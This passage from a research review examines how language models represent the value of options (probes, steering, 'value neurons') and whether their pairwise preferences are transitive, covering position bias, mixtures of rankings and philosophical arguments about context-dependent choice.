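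A second axis, called the "boundary axis", behaved more like preference. It is the difference between the activations for the paragraph written after the first positive feedback and those for the previous paragraph, in which the player discovered the rule. At layer 19, this axis ranked the preferred word highest more often after training, both in the list and in the answer. Steering a word in the list along the axis raised the rate at which the model chose that word from 38% to 44%. The effect is far smaller than the one in Gemma, but it shows that a model can represent the appeal of an option separately from confidence in its own answer.

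Williams describes a similar axis from an experiment by Han and colleagues. Han's team used reinforcement learning to train a small Qwen model to move through a maze, rewarding it for reaching one emoji and penalizing it for reaching another. The activations for the two outcomes pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the same axis tracked success on unrelated problems. Steering the activations towards the penalty direction increased backtracking and reduced the model's stated confidence, even in a version that had never been trained on the maze.

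In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for individual neurons, meaning single coordinates of the activation vector, that represent expected success. They trained a small nonlinear probe to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly. The training pushed the probe's estimate at each token to match its estimate at the next, and its final estimate to match the actual result. They then kept only the neurons with the largest probe weights. In layers 2 to 4 of a 14-billion-parameter model, fewer than 1% of a layer's neurons predicted success about as well as the whole layer. The predictions were moderately accurate before the model began its answer, and by the end of the answer their AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

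The researchers then set the top 1% of these "value neurons" to zero in a smaller model that had solved 75.2% of a set of mathematics problems. The table shows its accuracy after they changed one layer at a time.

| Neurons set to zero | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 13.6% | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Random neurons | 77.0% | 73.4% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
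| Neurons chosen by a next-token probe | 76.4% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 75.2% |

Removing the value neurons from layer 2 also cut accuracy on two other reasoning tests, by 40 and 16 points, but changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by less than 4 points. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because the value neurons may overlap with neurons that have unusually large activations. That overlap could matter a great deal because RMSNorm divides by the overall size of the activations, so deleting a few very large ones would enlarge all the rest. This might disrupt a long calculation more than a short factual answer, whether or not the deleted neurons represented value.

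In the same study, the researchers trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution raised or lowered the chance of success. They call the neurons it relies on dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal the difference between expected and actual reward. This signal is relative in the sense that it compares expected reward at two successive stages of one attempt. But it doesn't compare two options, and the researchers trained the probe to predict a difference in the first place.

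### How pleasant or good a text is

In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) had Gemma-2-9B play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earns that many points. In some prompts they told the model that choosing 3 would also cause pain, and in others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The model almost always avoided 3 when it came with pain and often gave up a point for pleasure.

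Linear probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly from the first two layers on, while a baseline that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.74. Other probes predicted the stated intensity of the pain or pleasure, explaining up to about 80% of its variance at the last token. However, the researchers tested the probes on the same prompts they had trained them on, and used only 18 levels of intensity for pain and 18 for pleasure. A linear probe that takes thousands of activations as input can separate almost any two groups of that size, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the model represents pain and pleasure differently.

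To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the pain prompts from those for the pleasure prompts and added the resulting direction to the network. Steering worked best on the output of attention at layer 14. It raised the log-odds of choosing 2 over 3 from 1.25 nats to 3.25, or lowered them to −0.94 when the sign was reversed, which is equivalent to changing the probability of choosing 2 over 3 from 78% to 96% or 28%. Small changes had almost no effect, and steering the main stream of activations at layer 13 had the opposite effect. Removing the direction at layer 15 shifted the log-odds by only 0.13 nats.

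The design also always paired pleasure with choosing 2 and pain with choosing 3, so the direction from pain to pleasure is also the direction from prompts that single out 3 to prompts that single out 2. Steering along it could make the model choose 2 because of the number rather than the pleasure. Pairing pain and pleasure with each number equally often would separate the two explanations.

In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) found a broader signal without training a probe. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and identified the direction along which its activations at the last token varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decision. Steering along it also changed how the model classified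 the tone of news headlines, even though that task used different answer letters. Steering shifted choices between pairs of words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but not between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". They found a similar direction in all eight models they tested.

The same direction separated true statements from false ones. For simple claims about the order of letters in the alphabet, positions along it correlated at 0.995 with positions along an axis derived from the truth of the claims. Lu and colleagues conclude that models represent "good" and "true" on a shared scale, which they call the valence-assent axis. Because they took their readings just before the answer, the axis may represent the verdict the model is about to give more than any value it assigns to the content. The preference probe from Gemma and Qwen also separated true from false statements, by 1.9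 and 1.3 standard deviations respectively, so it too may partly measure agreement.

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, report another kind of overlap, in which moral value had more influence on the studied models' judgements of grammar and economic worth than human norms would support. Removing the activation directions associated with morality corrected this. Such overlap could create a false sign of normalization. If a researcher added a cruel option to a menu, the probe readings for the other options might fall because the text had become morally worse, not because the new option had changed their value.

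Some studies ask about pleasure but come closer to measuring preference. Ren and colleagues, whose work Williams reviews, gave models two conversations presented as the models' own experiences and asked which had made them happier. A linear probe predicted the answers with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for utilities fitted directly to the answers. Williams points out that coherent answers don't show that the model was in a pleasant or unpleasant state when it read the conversations, because a preference or a belief about its own feelings could also produce such answers. These probes assign each conversation a single utility, so they have the same limitation for studying normalization as the task probes.

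### Why a difference probe cannot show relative value

A natural way to look for relative value is to subtract one option's activations from the other's and train a linear probe on the difference. If the probe predicts the choice, it may seem that the network represents a comparison. But for two options with activation vectors h_A and h_B, and a vector of weights w, the score is

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B.

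Here w·h is the weighted sum of an option's activations. The probe scores A and B with the same weights and subtracts one score from the other. A probe that reads a separate value for each option does the same. Giving the two options different weights doesn't help, because the result is still one number from A plus one number from B.

A difference probe also cannot represent a cycle. Write S(A,B) for its score when it compares A with B. Then

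S(A,B) + S(B,C) + S(C,A) = 0,

because each option's score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The three scores can't all be positive, so the probe can't predict that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Even if a model's preferences formed a cycle, a difference probe would get at least one of the three choices wrong.

A successful difference probe doesn't show that values are absolute, either. If the model reads both options together, the probe's reading for A may already depend on B. Suppose A has a value of 60 and B has a value of 40. Dividing each by 10 plus their total gives 0.55 and 0.36. A is higher either way, so the probe is equally accurate. To tell absolute values from normalized ones, researchers need to track A's own reading as B changes.

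*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows how easily the mistake can happen. The study used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times, and pairs of chatbot replies in which a person had preferred one. An early version of the paper reported that a difference probe picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time, while a probe that judged replies one at a time was right only 21.75% of the time. It concluded that the model stores preference mainly as a comparison.

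The current version withdraws that conclusion. The early probes had been tested on examples derived from their own training pairs. With 32,000 pairs for training and 8,000 separate pairs for testing, the difference probe was right 61.5% of the time. The probe trained on single replies was right 60.8% of the time when each pair was ranked by comparing its scores for the two replies. The gap of 0.7 points had a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.7, so the true gap could be zero.

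Unlike a linear probe, a nonlinear network can respond to combinations of the two replies. Kirin therefore compared a network that scored each reply separately with one that read both together. The first was right 64.9% of the time and the second 65.6%. The interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 percentage points, which counted as unresolved under a rule set before the test. Two secondary comparisons found no advantage above one point for reading the replies together.

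Even a clear advantage would not have been evidence of normalization inside the language model. Ouro processed each reply in a separate copy of the conversation, without the other reply, so any comparison took place in the network that took the activations as input. The preferences were also those of the people who judged the replies, not those of the model.

The study also shows that the order of the replies can distort measured accuracy. The early version reported 95.2% accuracy for a larger nonlinear evaluator, but always placed the preferred reply first. In a repeat of that test, the evaluator was right 94.9% of the time with the preferred reply first and 19.2% with it second. When Kirin combined its scores from both orders, accuracy was 64.7%. An experiment on menus could have the same flaw if it always listed the best option first.

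### Readings taken beside rival options

No published study appears to have read the value of one option from a language model's activations while making the alternatives better or worse. The table shows what the model's context contained when researchers took each reading.

| Reading | What the model had in view | Rival options |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probe, Gilg and colleagues | One task | None |
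| Value axis, Jiang and colleagues | Its own answer so far | None in most tests |
| Boundary axis, Jiang and colleagues | A list of four or five words | Random words |
| Value neurons, Xu and colleagues | One problem | None |
| Pain and pleasure, Bianco and Shiller | Three numbers with points | One option varied, with one reading for the whole prompt |
| Valence-assent axis, Lu and colleagues | One statement | None |
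| Human preference, Kirin | One reply | None |

The boundary axis comes closest, because it gives a separate reading for each word in a list. But Jiang and colleagues counted only how often the preferred word ranked highest, and dividing every reading by the same positive number, or subtracting the same amount from each, would leave that ranking unchanged. Their data could still be useful, because training raised the appeal of one word. If the network divides by the value of the menu, the readings for words listed after that word should fall. For a given model, the readings for words listed before it should be the same whichever word follows, because causal attention prevents earlier positions from drawing on later ones.

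However, such a test would need a different measure from the one Jiang and colleagues used, the cosine between the activations and the axis. The cosine divides by the overall size of the activation vector, so if a longer or more varied list made unrelated activations larger, it would fall even if the component along the axis stayed the same.

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports a behavioural experiment in which models rated, from −50 to 50, how they would feel about the results of gambles worth between 20 pence and £12. Each outcome appeared in its own prompt, after a record of the model's earlier answers, or in a list with all the others. The same model's ratings could differ markedly between these presentations. When it judged outcomes alone, its ratings rose more slowly as amounts grew, as people's do. The study did not read activations, and moving from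 a single outcome to a full list changes much more than the quality of one alternative. A model could also rescale its answers to fit the rating scale while its internal values stayed the same.

A probe may also miss the rejected option's value if it is applied too late. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model chose between two actions. A probe could read the consequences of the chosen action but found no additional signal for those of the rejected one. The result is exploratory and applies to only one type of probe. In an earlier test in the same study, a simple baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's actual choice reached 19.5% accuracy, compared with 2.0% for the probe. A study of normalization would need a similar baseline, because researchers can infer much about each option's value from the menu's text and the model's choice alone.

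## How transitive language models' preferences are

Probes have not settled whether language models normalize value, but choices between pairs of options can rule out some possibilities. Normalization can produce preference cycles if it scales each attribute separately, but not if it scales a single value for each option. So if a model's choices form more cycles than noise would produce, scalar divisive normalization can't explain the excess. Researchers disagree about how coherent models' choices are, partly because they use different standards of transitivity.

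### Few cycles in the largest models

The main evidence for coherence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models on their 500 outcomes. They drew random sets of three outcomes and estimated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as models became more capable, to below 1% in the largest ones. Random answers would form a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers to three pairs are cycles.

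Other results support the same conclusion. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in larger models. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities also correlated strongly across seven languages, different wordings and different option labels. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

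The fall in cycles probably reflects firmer preferences as well as better ordering. If a model ranks three outcomes consistently but picks the better one in each pair only 70% of the time, sampling one answer per pair will produce a cycle 21% of the time, almost as often as random answers would. If it picks the better one 99% of the time, the cycle rate drops to 1%. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were also more decisive, which may explain part of the trend. A cycle rate below 1% is still good evidence of a ranking.

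The outcomes also range from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so many of the sets were probably easy to rank. Cycles seem to be more common when the options are closer. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to the same question, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5 as judges. Its worked example leaves out cases where the first two choices do not form a chain, such as when B beats both A and C. If the reported rates leave them out too, random answers would produce a cycle rate of 50%, not 25%. Buchanan and Foster also leave out these cases when they score transitivity.

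Choices between pairs are less likely to fit a single ranking when there are more options. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models to compare seven kinds of moral violation, two at a time, and say which was worse. The violations included emotional harm, disloyalty and the destruction of something sacred. The researchers repeated the 21 comparisons at six levels of severity and in two orders of presentation, giving 60 sets of choices across the five models. In 36 sets (60%), the model's more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Random answers would do so about 0.24% of the time, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of answers are rankings.

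Cycles could have been rare despite the 40% failure rate. Each set of seven options contains 35 triples, and a cycle in any triple makes the whole set fail. If cycles occurred independently, a rate of about 1.5% per triple would produce this result. However, the models' rankings were seldom firm. Every choice reached 90% in only eight of the 60 sets, and six of those eight came from GPT-5.2.

### Many failures of strong transitivity

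Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reach a less favourable conclusion. They tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters on four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs. They used four wordings, showed the options in both orders, and labelled them with random letters.

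They measured how far choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity. For three items ranked A, B, C by overall win rate, the shortfall is

max(max(p(A,B), p(B,C)) − p(A,C), 0).

If the probability of choosing A over B is 0.9, B over C is 0.8 and A over C is 0.7, the shortfall is 0.2, the difference between 0.9 and 0.7. A limited number of samples will inevitably produce some shortfall. If all three true probabilities were equal, the measured p(A,C) would fall below at least one of the others about two thirds of the time. The researchers therefore simulated choices from a model in which the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between their overall win rates. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case.

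This was also true of each combination of wording and order separately. The median excess over the simulations ranged from 0.0002, for Qwen 3.6 on city populations, to 0.092, for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas. Assigning labels randomly should also have kept a preference for particular letters from favouring particular items.

The size of the shortfalls is more informative than the share of sets that fail. For city populations, the paper gives failure rates of 12% for Gemma 4 31B, 40% for Qwen 2.5 and 42% for DeepSeek-R1. But it also gives an average of 5.7% when discussing DeepSeek-R1's errors on the same task, and it doesn't explain the difference.

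### Improved options that win less often

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether improving an outcome makes a model choose it more often. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and varied one property of each, such as a generator's quality, from poor to excellent. Each outcome became a ladder of seven steps, with the original in the middle. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the ladders, people reviewed them, and GPT-5.5 checked that each step was an improvement, which left 100 of the 146 ladders.

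Each model then compared every step with each of 30 fixed statements 20 times, with the order reversed in half of the trials. A ladder passes against a given statement if its win rate never falls from one step to the next. The table shows the share of the 3,000 ladder-statement pairs that passed, for the models tested both with and without reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
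| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average score across all 16 configurations was 59.5%. Reasoning raised the score in five of the six models. Size had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the full GPT-5.4 in both conditions, and Ministral, with 3 billion parameters, scored 58.2% without reasoning. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average.

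The measure is strict enough to count a fall from ten wins in 20 to nine as a failure. Most curves came close to a steady trend, and the best-fitting trend explained 93% of the variation in win rates on average. But the measure also passes flat curves, so a model that answered "A" to every question would produce a win rate of exactly half at every step and get a perfect score.

This leniency may affect the comparison between models. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rate barely changed from step to step. With reasoning, its choices showed a significant upward trend in only 58% of combinations, compared with 86% for GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning. Reasoning also made significant trends less common in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from flatter curves instead of better ordering.

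### How both findings can be true

The ladder experiment also tests strong transitivity. If a model prefers an improved option A+ to the original A, strong transitivity requires A+ to do at least as well as A against any rival B. If the model chooses A over B 90% of the time but A+ over B only 80% of the time, it violates this requirement, but A and A+ both still beat B, so there is no cycle. A cycle appears only if the rate falls from above 50% for A to below 50% for A+, so that A beats B, B beats A+, and A+ beats A.

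A model's choices can violate strong transitivity for every three options and still almost never form a cycle. Suppose a model picks A over B 99.9% of the time, B over C 99.9% of the time, and A over C 99.5% of the time. Strong transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 99.9% of the time, so these choices violate it. Yet sampling one answer per pair gives a cycle only about 0.5% of the time. The low cycle rate that Mazeika et al. found is therefore compatible with the failures that Chawla et al. and Ajayi et al. found.

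The studies also covered different models and questions, so some of the difference in their results may be real. Chawla and colleagues report individual cycles. In one, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

### What strong transitivity assumes

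Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ranking can explain the failures they found, however noisy the choices. Their argument relies on the claim that every random utility model, meaning every model that adds random noise to the options' utilities, satisfies strong transitivity. This holds only if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. The probability of choosing A over B is then

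p(A,B) = F(u_A − u_B),

where F is an increasing function. If A's utility is the highest and C's the lowest, the gap between A and C is at least as large as either of the other gaps, so p(A,C) is at least as large as either of the other probabilities.

The argument fails if some options are noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 3 for A and 0.5 for B and C. The model will choose A over B 63% of the time, B over C 92% and A over C 74%. Strong transitivity fails, although the average utilities never change. A language model might well be less certain about some items, such as the half-life of an obscure isotope, than about others.

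Mazeika and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with a separate variance for each outcome. Chawla and colleagues cite it as an example of the models their test rules out, but the failures they observed are consistent with it. Their simulations also use the gap in overall win rates to approximate the gap in utilities, which is accurate only when the utilities are fairly close. Error from this approximation might explain the smallest excess shortfalls, but probably not the largest.

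### Order effects

Sampling noise can create cycles among options that are nearly tied. If a model has a 55% chance of choosing A over B, B will still win a majority of 20 samples about a quarter of the time. Noise cannot explain most of the evidence here, though, because Chawla and colleagues simulated it and Wasson and colleagues read the model's first-token probabilities directly.

Position bias is a stronger candidate. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B on pairs of résumés and of paint colours for a child's room. The models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. At temperature zero, all three models chose the same position at least 98% of the time in every colour comparison.

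Mazeika and colleagues interpret this pattern as indifference, but Yin and colleagues found that models showing it often still have a preference. When they raised the temperature to 1 and counted choices across both orders, one colour was significantly more popular in eight of the 12 comparisons. They had deliberately chosen closely matched pairs, so position probably matters less when one option is clearly better. Mazeika and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, so their fitted utilities should reflect many of these weak preferences.

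A consistent ranking combined with position bias can produce a cycle. Suppose A, B and C have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, and the option listed first gains 1 nat. If A always comes before B and C, and B always comes before C, the log-odds are

- A against B: 0 − 0.6 + 1 = 0.4, so A wins.
- B against C: 0.6 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.4, so B wins.
- A against C: 0 − 1.2 + 1 = −0.2, so C wins.

This weakens one of Chawla and colleagues' controls. Analysing each order separately does not remove position bias, because the same item in each pair always comes first. Their main analysis combines both orders, but it also combines four wordings, and the model's preferences might change with the wording. Combining the two orders within each wording would solve both problems.

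Yin and colleagues found that the bias varies with the quality of the options, so averaging probabilities may still not be enough. With a gap of 1 nat and no bias, the better option wins 73% of the time. With a gap of 2 nats and a bias of 3 nats, it wins 99% of the time in one order and 27% in the other, an average of 63%. The larger preference looks weaker, which could break strong transitivity but could not create a cycle. Averaging the log-odds instead, as Buchanan and Foster do, gives the correct gap of 2 nats.

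Position bias may also explain much of what Wasson and colleagues found. Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set of Grok's choices, the violation ranked worst became the second least serious. When the researchers averaged each model's choices over both orders and all six levels of severity, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and these rankings were very similar.

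Wasson and colleagues consider this agreement an artefact of averaging, because the combined rankings did not match those from the separate sets. Averaging pushes probabilities towards the middle and can hide inconsistencies, but averaging over the two orders could also have removed position bias and revealed a real ranking. Averaging over order separately at each level of severity would help show which explanation is right.

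### Several consistent rankings

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's choices come from a mixture of rankings, each of them consistent. They estimate the probability of choosing item i over item j as

p(i,j) = sum over rankings k of π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−(θ_ik − θ_jk)))].

Here π_k is the share of comparisons that use ranking k, θ_ik is item i's score in that ranking, and α_k is the probability of choosing by a coin flip instead. The researchers allowed up to five rankings.

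In the earlier example of a cycle produced by consistent rankings, all three were equally common, but their shares can differ. Suppose a model judges three jokes by a different standard on different occasions:

| Standard | Share of comparisons | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Wordplay | 40% | A, B, C |
| Surprise | 35% | B, C, A |
| Brevity | 25% | C, A, B |

A beats B when the standard is wordplay or brevity, which together account for 65% of comparisons. B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, forming a cycle. If one standard applied in more than half of comparisons, the majority preference in every pair would follow that standard's ranking, and there would be no cycle.

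Strong transitivity can fail when a model switches between only two rankings. If it ranks the options A-B-C 60% of the time and B-C-A 40% of the time, it will choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C every time, and A over C only 60% of the time. This is another way a model can often violate strong transitivity without having any cycles.

The estimated number of rankings, weighted by how often the model used each one, ranged from 1.0 to 4.9. In most cases the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and the half-lives. The human answers to the moral dilemmas also fitted a mixture, of three rankings, which is unsurprising because they came from different people. The main ranking, with a weight of 59%, favored children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favored high-status people such as doctors and executives.

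A model can have multiple rankings without having multiple values. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among US cities by population in two rankings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ranking. Denver is actually the 19th largest, so the model seems to have been confused about a fact.

A mixture of rankings also can't be the whole explanation. In eight combinations of model and task, Chawla and colleagues' method found just one ranking. Their formula guarantees strong transitivity when there is only one ranking, yet the median excess shortfall in those eight cases was between 0.011 and 0.077. Position bias or unequal noise could be responsible.

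Wasson and colleagues tested the idea more generally, by checking whether any mixture of rankings could produce each set of choices. For three options, every mixture must satisfy

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2,

because a single ranking can agree with at most two of these three preferences. Only 13 of the 60 sets (22%) were compatible with a mixture, fewer than the 36 that fitted one ranking by majority. This is possible because a set can have a clear order but the wrong strengths of preference. If A beats B 95% of the time, B beats C 95% and A beats C 60%, there is no cycle, but the sum is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.40 = 2.30. Each set used only one order of presentation, so position bias could have caused many of these failures.

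When a model answers with a single token, the mixture of rankings can describe its probabilities but not how the model produces them. The logits for a given prompt barely vary, so the model can't draw a ranking at random and then apply it. A model that reasons first could do so, because its sampled reasoning might use a different standard each time.

### Telling a mixture from comparison by attribute

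Comparing options attribute by attribute can also produce cycles, as in the example of the three flats. No one appears to have tested directly whether such comparisons cause the cycles found in language models. The people in the moral dilemmas differ in attributes such as age, gender and profession, so comparing them this way might explain cycles like the one involving the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

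Neither explanation fits the falling win rates in the ladder experiment. If every ranking in a mixture puts A+ above A, then A+ beats B in every ranking where A does. Under the attribute rules, improving one attribute never makes an option do worse against a single rival. Position bias that varies with quality could explain the falls. Suppose A leads B by 0.5 nats and the bias is 0.2 nats, so that A wins in both orders at temperature zero. If A+ leads B by 1 nat but the bias is 1.5 nats, A+ wins in only one order, and the win rate drops from 100% to 50%. Changes in wording that affect how the model interprets a step may also cause some of the falls.

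The table shows what each explanation can produce when there are enough samples to make chance errors negligible.

| Explanation | Strong transitivity fails | Cycles | Regularity fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utilities, equal noise | No | No | No |
| Fixed utilities, unequal noise | Yes | No | No |
| Position bias, one order only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of rankings | Yes | Yes, if not too firm | No |
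| Comparison by attribute | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Divisive, one value per option | No | No | Yes, if noise is low |

After correcting for position bias, researchers could distinguish a mixture from comparison by attribute in three ways:

- **Add a decoy.** If a ranking puts A first on a menu of three, it also puts A first when one of the others is removed. No mixture of fixed rankings can therefore make A more popular by adding an option. Pairwise normalization can, as when a decoy raised A's share from 50% to 66% in the earlier example. The test should use options that already form a cycle, so that it bears on the cause of that cycle.
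- **Look for firm cycles.** The three probabilities in a cycle can't average more than two thirds under a mixture. With pairwise normalization and a softmax slope of 20, each flat beats the next 66% of the time, which a mixture could also produce. At a slope of 30 the figure is 73%, which would rule out a mixture.
- **Reuse the model's reasoning.** A researcher could have a model write a short passage about how it will judge the options, and then insert the same passage before all three comparisons. If different passages lead to different rankings, choices that follow any one passage should be transitive, and the cycle should appear only in the average over passages. If the model compares options by attribute, the cycle could persist after a single passage that tells it to consider every attribute.

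## Whether context-dependent choice means incoherent preferences

Adding an option can change how a language model chooses between two others, and its choices between pairs often fit no fixed set of utilities. It is tempting to conclude that such a model has no coherent preferences. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. A model's choices reveal its preferences over the options.
2. The options are the same in every menu.
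3. Coherent preferences rank the same options in the same way, whatever else is on the menu.
4. Therefore, a model whose ranking of two options depends on the menu does not have coherent preferences.

The argument works only if context changes how the chooser ranks the options, not just the odds of choosing each one. For example, a chooser that uses divisive normalization with one value per option still has a single ranking, but follows it less reliably on some menus. Preference cycles and decoys that reverse a preference are harder to reconcile with coherent preferences, though even in these cases all three premises are open to doubt.

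### Menus that change the options

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen disputes the idea that an option stays the same when the menu changes. In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms. In one example, a dinner guest finds a single apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing, though she would have taken an apple if there had been two. This pair of choices violates the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, because she prefers nothing to an apple in one case and an apple to nothing in the other. Her choices are still reasonable, because taking an apple means taking the last one only when the basket holds one.

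In another example, the menu carries information. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea and you accept. If the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine, you would have stayed at home. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain that choosing "tea" can lead to different outcomes. You prefer tea in a house that seems free of cocaine to staying at home, but you prefer staying at home to tea in a house where people take cocaine. The offer of cocaine shows you which kind of house it is.

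Menus can carry information in experiments too. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, argue that people who don't know what a good score looks like treat the options as a sample. In one study, students set salaries for applicants to a job that used an invented programming language. One had a 3.8 grade average and had written 10 programs in the language, while the other had a 3.1 average and had written 70. The first got the higher salary when each student saw only one applicant, and the second did when students saw both. A student who sees only the first applicant can't tell that 10 programs is few. The researchers then showed other students a single applicant along with the first group's estimates of how much experience applicants usually had. The same reversal appeared, so the change in beliefs was enough to produce it.

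Inferences of this kind can even create a cycle. McKenzie and colleagues describe an experiment with three sound systems rated on three invented attributes. As with the three flats, each system beat one rival on two attributes and lost to the other on two. If you don't know how much a difference on any attribute matters, choosing the system that wins on two of them is a reasonable guess. A third of the participants chose in cycles too reliably for a mixture of consistent rankings to explain.

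This defence works only if people forget the earlier pairs, because someone who remembered all three systems could judge them on one scale. A language model meets this condition when it receives each pair in a separate prompt, because it has no record of the others. The defence is less convincing for familiar attributes such as price or years of experience, which appear throughout a model's training text. Researchers could test the defence by stating the usual range of each attribute in the prompt. If a menu effect comes from guesses about the range, the effect should shrink.

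### How far redescription can go

Sen's guest becomes consistent once we distinguish "the last apple" from "one of two apples". The philosopher John Broome warned that this method could excuse anyone. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, sets out his example. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He explains that he would look like a coward if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering. If we split staying at home into two options, he has a single ranking, from best to worst:

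- home, when the alternative is Rome
- Rome
- mountaineering
- home, when the alternative is mountaineering.

But we can remove any cycle by making the available alternative part of each option's description. Transitivity would then rule out nothing, which Broome calls the emptiness problem.

Bossert and Suzumura's formal answer to Sen has a similar weakness. They list the options that a norm forbids on each menu, and require the chosen option to be at least as good as every permitted one. If the norm forbids taking the last apple, a preference for apples over nothing explains both of the guest's choices. However, they place almost no restrictions on the list, so a list that forbade everything except what the chooser picked would make any behaviour consistent. The method is therefore informative only if someone specifies the norm before looking at the choices.

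Broome proposed two possible limits on how finely outcomes can be distinguished. One treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other allows any distinction but requires indifference between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Both would probably allow preferences to depend on whether an apple is the last one, because politeness is a good reason to leave it. Neither would allow a preference for flat X to depend on whether flat Y is the alternative, unless Y changes something about living in X.

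These limits require someone to judge what it is rational to care about. Followers of David Hume reject such judgements because they hold that any consistent preferences are acceptable. Dreier suggested asking instead whether Maurice would prefer home-when-the-alternative-is-Rome to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, but a "yes" would show that he cares about the comparison. Mamou replies that a reasonable person could fail this test. Someone might have the same cycle because visiting Rome makes her homesick when she could have stayed at home. Her explanation is as good as Maurice's, but she could still answer "no". On Mamou's view, decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything the chooser cares about, so we can't use it to determine which description is right.

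When a language model chooses on someone's behalf, the instructions can determine whether a context-dependent choice is a mistake. In the hiring experiments described earlier, the prompt specified that two qualifications were equally important. Adding a decoy did not change the original candidates' qualifications, so GPT-4's shift in choice was a mistake by that standard. Without such instructions, a proposed redescription needs independent support. For example, if a model favours a candidate who dominates a decoy because it values choices that are easy to justify, it should also favour such choices when there are only two options.

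### What a money pump shows

The money pump is the usual argument against preference cycles. *Money-Pump Arguments*, a philosophical defence of it, begins with three academic contracts from 1955:

- A is a full professorship at $5,000.
- B is an associate professorship at $5,500.
- C is an assistant professorship at $6,000.

Suppose you prefer contract A to B and B to C, because a higher rank is worth a slightly lower salary, but prefer C to A because C pays much more. If you start with A and the dean charges you $20 for each swap, from A to C, C to B, and B back to A, you end up with your original contract and $60 less.

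You could avoid this loss if you knew the dean's plan. You would foresee that once you held B, you would pay to swap it for A, so accepting the second swap would leave you with A and a loss of $60. Refusing it would leave you with C and a loss of $20. You prefer C, so you would refuse, and you would have paid $20 for a contract you like better than the one you started with.

A different series of offers works even against someone with foresight. The dean makes each offer only if you refuse the one before:

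1. Pay $20 to keep A, with no further offers.
2. Swap A for B at no charge.
3. Swap A for C at no charge.

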